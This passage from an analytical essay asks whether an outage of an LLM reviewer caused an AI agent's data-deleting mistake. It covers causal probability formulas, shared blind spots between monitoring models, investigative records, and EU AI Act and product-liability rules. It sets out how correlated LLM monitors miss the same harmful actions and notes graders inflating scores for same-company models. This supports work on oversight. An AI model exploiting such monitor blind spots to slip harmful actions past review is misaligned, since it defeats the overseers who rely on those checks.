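The formula assumes exogeneity, which means that jobs run during outages are otherwise like jobs run at other times. This could easily be false. If the reviewer tends to fail on busy nights, when the agent handles harder jobs, the harder jobs cause some of the extra losses. Suppose the jobs that ran during outages would have lost records 4 per cent of the time even with a working reviewer. PN is then (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.05, or 0.2, which is half the value calculated under exogeneity. This error would be hard to notice in the company's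 overall figures. If one job in ten runs during an outage, the loss rate across all jobs with the reviewer always on would be 3.1 per cent, instead of the 3.0 per cent that exogeneity implies.

Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit in which the formula instead understates PN. In a randomised trial, 16 out of 1,000 patients who took a drug died, compared with 14 out of 1,000 who did not. From these figures, the formula gives a PN of only 0.125. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 out of 1,000 users died and 28 out of 1,000 non-users did. Combining the two sets of data raises PN to 1. Dying patients had avoided the drug, so the few who chose it and died would all have lived without it. Likewise, a monitor with a small average benefit could have prevented the particular failures that happened while it was off.

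The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that a working reviewer never causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened. It might cause one if a flag made staff stop a job halfway and left the database damaged. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a lower bound on PN, which for the photo company could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. If PN were 1, a working reviewer would prevent every loss that occurs when it is off and cause every loss that occurs when it is on. That is far-fetched, but the loss rates alone cannot rule it out.

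Staff who stop half of flagged actions complicate the analysis, because the same flag may or may not lead them to stop an action. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives bounds for processes that involve chance. It uses a version of monotonicity under which an outage never makes a loss less likely. The company can partly check this assumption, because the actual loss rate should be no lower than the rate with the reviewer always on and no higher than the rate with it always off. In the example, the actual rate is 3.2 per cent, and the other two are 3 and 5 per cent, which is compatible with the assumption but doesn't prove it.

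The agent's behaviour involves chance too, so the investigators have to keep its recorded actions fixed. If they reran the whole job from the start, the records might survive in 97 runs out of 100 with the reviewer on and 95 out of 100 with it off, because the agent usually doesn't make this mistake. Looking only at the runs with the reviewer on, the investigators would see what seems like strong evidence that the outage caused the loss.

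### More likely than not

A civil court requires PN to be above 0.5, so at 0.4 a customer would fail to prove that the outage caused the loss. The outage would also fall short of the ATSB's 66 per cent threshold for a contributing factor, but it would meet the looser international aviation definition.

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which corresponds to a PN above 0.5 when both assumptions hold. They call this rule conservative because PN can be higher than the formula suggests when monotonicity fails. As long as outages are not linked to riskier jobs, a relative risk above 2 proves that PN is above 0.5, but a lower one, such as the example's 1.67 or so, does not prove that PN is below 0.5.

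The result depends heavily on how often staff stopped flagged actions. If they had stopped more than 62.5 per cent instead of 50 per cent, the chance of prevention would have passed 0.5, and at 82.5 per cent it would have reached 0.66. If the reviewer had blocked flagged actions automatically, the chance of prevention would have been 0.8. Awkwardly, the more often staff ignored the reviewer, the easier it is to argue that its failure did no harm, but if the company made that argument, it would have to explain why its staff ignored half of the warnings.

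A threshold also gives strange results over many cases. If 100 similar losses happened during outages, a working reviewer would have prevented about 40 of them, but every claim would fail. If PN were 0.6, every claim could succeed, including about 40 for losses that would have happened anyway. A court has to decide each case one way or the other, but an engineer deciding whether to pay for a more reliable reviewer can use the estimate of 40 preventable losses directly.

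### When monitors share blind spots

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 treats staff as equally likely to stop any kind of flagged action, but the 50 per cent is an average. Suppose half of the earlier flags were for obvious deletions, and staff stopped nine in ten of those. The other half were for changes to settings, and staff stopped one in ten. The agent in variant B changed a setting, so the right calculation is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. The actions that are hardest for the software to recognise may also be hard for staff to recognise.

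Two language models can overlap in the same way. Suppose the offline reviewer's maker has withdrawn the version the company used, so the investigators cannot rerun it and know only that it missed 20 of 100 harmful actions in an earlier test. Suppose too that a second reviewer, from a different maker but with the same miss rate, was working that night and approved the change. If the models make mistakes independently, the offline reviewer would still have had an 80 per cent chance of flagging the change. If they tend to miss the same things, the working reviewer's mistake is evidence that the offline one would have missed the change too.

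Engineers have a simple way to describe such overlaps in equipment, called the beta factor. It is the share of one component's failures that also disable its partner. If each component fails with probability Q and the beta factor is β, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The βQ term covers failures with a shared cause, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For the two tank alarms with a common power supply, Q is about 0.011 (0.01 for the alarm itself plus 0.001 for the supply), and β is about 9 per cent. A joint failure is therefore about nine times as likely as it would be if each alarm had its own, equally unreliable supply.

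For the reviewers, a "failure" is a harmful action that the model passes, so Q is 0.2. The table shows how β changes the result for variant B, assuming staff still stop half of the flagged actions.

| β | Harmful actions both reviewers miss, out of 100 | Chance the dead reviewer would have flagged what the working one missed | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 74% | 0.37 |
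| 0.5 | 11 | 45% | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 19% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 0 |

Recent measurements suggest that different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

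*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a higher figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. For a company with several reviewers, this is an argument for acting on any single flag instead of waiting for a majority, although staff would then have to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

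These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not beta factors, because β depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. A reviewer can be wrong about a harmful action only by passing it, so two reviewers that are both wrong always give the same answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to what an investigator needs. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

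If the two reviewers' misses were correlated at 0.77, both would miss about 16 harmful actions out of 100 (0.2² + 0.77 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.163). This is close to the table's row for a β of 0.8, so the chance of prevention would be about 0.1 instead of 0.4. With a correlation of 0.2, as between people, the chance would be 0.32. Forecasting is a different task from spotting a bad deletion, so the 0.1 is only an illustration. In this example, though, assuming the reviewers' misses are independent could exaggerate the failed reviewer's importance fourfold.

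Better models may not solve this. Suppose an upgrade halves each reviewer's misses to 10 out of 100 but raises β from 0.5 to 0.9, because more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The number both miss then falls only from 11 to 9. Pairing a language model with a simple rule that blocks the deletion of any account with a recent order would probably leave fewer shared blind spots than pairing it with another language model.

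The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Some gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent might likewise accept the agent's mistake of treating two people with the same surname and address as one customer.

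None of this is a reason to reduce the original estimate. The 80 flags in 100 replays were for the action that did the damage, so they already include the effect of any shared blind spot. Overlap matters when investigators cannot replay the event and have to rely on a general test score.

### The records an investigator needs

Most of the numbers in this example would be unavailable unless the company and the reviewer's maker had kept the right records beforehand. An investigator would need:

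- the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results, with times;
- a working copy of the reviewer as it was before the faulty update, including its instructions and the threshold at which it raised a flag;
- the log of the outage, showing when it began, who knew and who allowed the agent to keep running;
- the gate's rules on that date, and every command it held;
- in variant A, exactly what the employee saw and how long she took to approve it;
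- staff decisions on earlier flags, sorted by type of action;
- the number of false alarms on ordinary jobs;
- loss rates with the reviewer on and off, and what else differed between those jobs;
- test results showing which actions each reviewer missed, as well as how many.

The item most easily lost is the copy of the reviewer. The reviewer's maker will want to replace the faulty version quickly, which could destroy the only means of running the replay.

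### Reporting the loss under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some companies will have to report a loss like this before they know whether a dead monitor mattered. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm:

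- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this with a form of the but-for test. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. The draft also accepts cases in which this is only "reasonably likely" or more probable than not, without choosing between the two. It lists temporary downtime as an example of an incident or malfunction, so the reviewer's answer may depend on which standard applies. A 0.4 chance of prevention might count as "reasonably likely", but it is not more probable than not.

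"Indirectly" covers harm that passes through a person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on the misreading and harms the patient. So the employee's approval in variant A would not necessarily break the causal link. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, but a provider should expect someone who approves dozens of routine prompts a day to approve a bad one eventually.

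The provider does not need to finish its causal analysis before reporting. Under *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and in any event within 15 days. Under the European Commission's draft, those days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first.

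The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include updating software, modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools. The provider could therefore have to inform the authorities before replacing the faulty version of the reviewer if the reviewer is part of the system.

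The photo company would probably not have to report, because its agent is probably not a high-risk system. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The same agent might be high-risk if it maintained records used to decide who receives a public benefit. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's separate draft on classification treats connected AI systems with a high-risk purpose as one system. Human involvement does not change the classification, so a company could not avoid the rules by adding an employee who approves the agent's actions.

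Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery that already have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until December 2027. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that some providers will have to report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

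The European Commission published its guidance as a draft in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) reported that a final version would follow a consultation, so the wording of the causal test could change.

Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office.

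Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes another duty, which has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers of digital products have 24 hours to give an early warning of a severe security incident or an actively exploited vulnerability. If an attacker had caused the reviewer's outage, the reviewer's maker might have had to report it within a day, whether or not the outage made a difference to the records being deleted.

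### Claiming compensation under EU product law

A customer who lost family photographs could also sue the reviewer's maker. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. The previous directive still covers earlier ones.

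Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so the directive could cover the customer's photographs but not the company's order records.

The customer must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", which describes the reviewer well, a court must consider any failure to do so when judging whether the product is defective. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes the causal link. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the customer shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

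EU courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that that particular device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the same court allowed national judges to infer both a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

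The maker can rebut these presumptions. In variant B, it could use the replays to argue that a working reviewer had only a 40 per cent chance of saving the photographs. Its case would be stronger in variant A, where the chance was 10 per cent. The employee's approval of the deletion would not by itself reduce the maker's liability, because under Article 13 a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when the act and the defect both caused the damage. But that rule applies only if the defect was a cause, so the maker could still argue that the employee would have approved the deletion anyway.

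The manufacturer also could not escape liability by showing that the reviewer worked when it was first sold, because that defence does not apply when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control.

The presumptions matter most when evidence is missing. If the customer makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A maker that has deleted the old version of its reviewer may be unable to rebut the presumed causal link, because it can no longer run the replays to show how little difference a working reviewer would have made.
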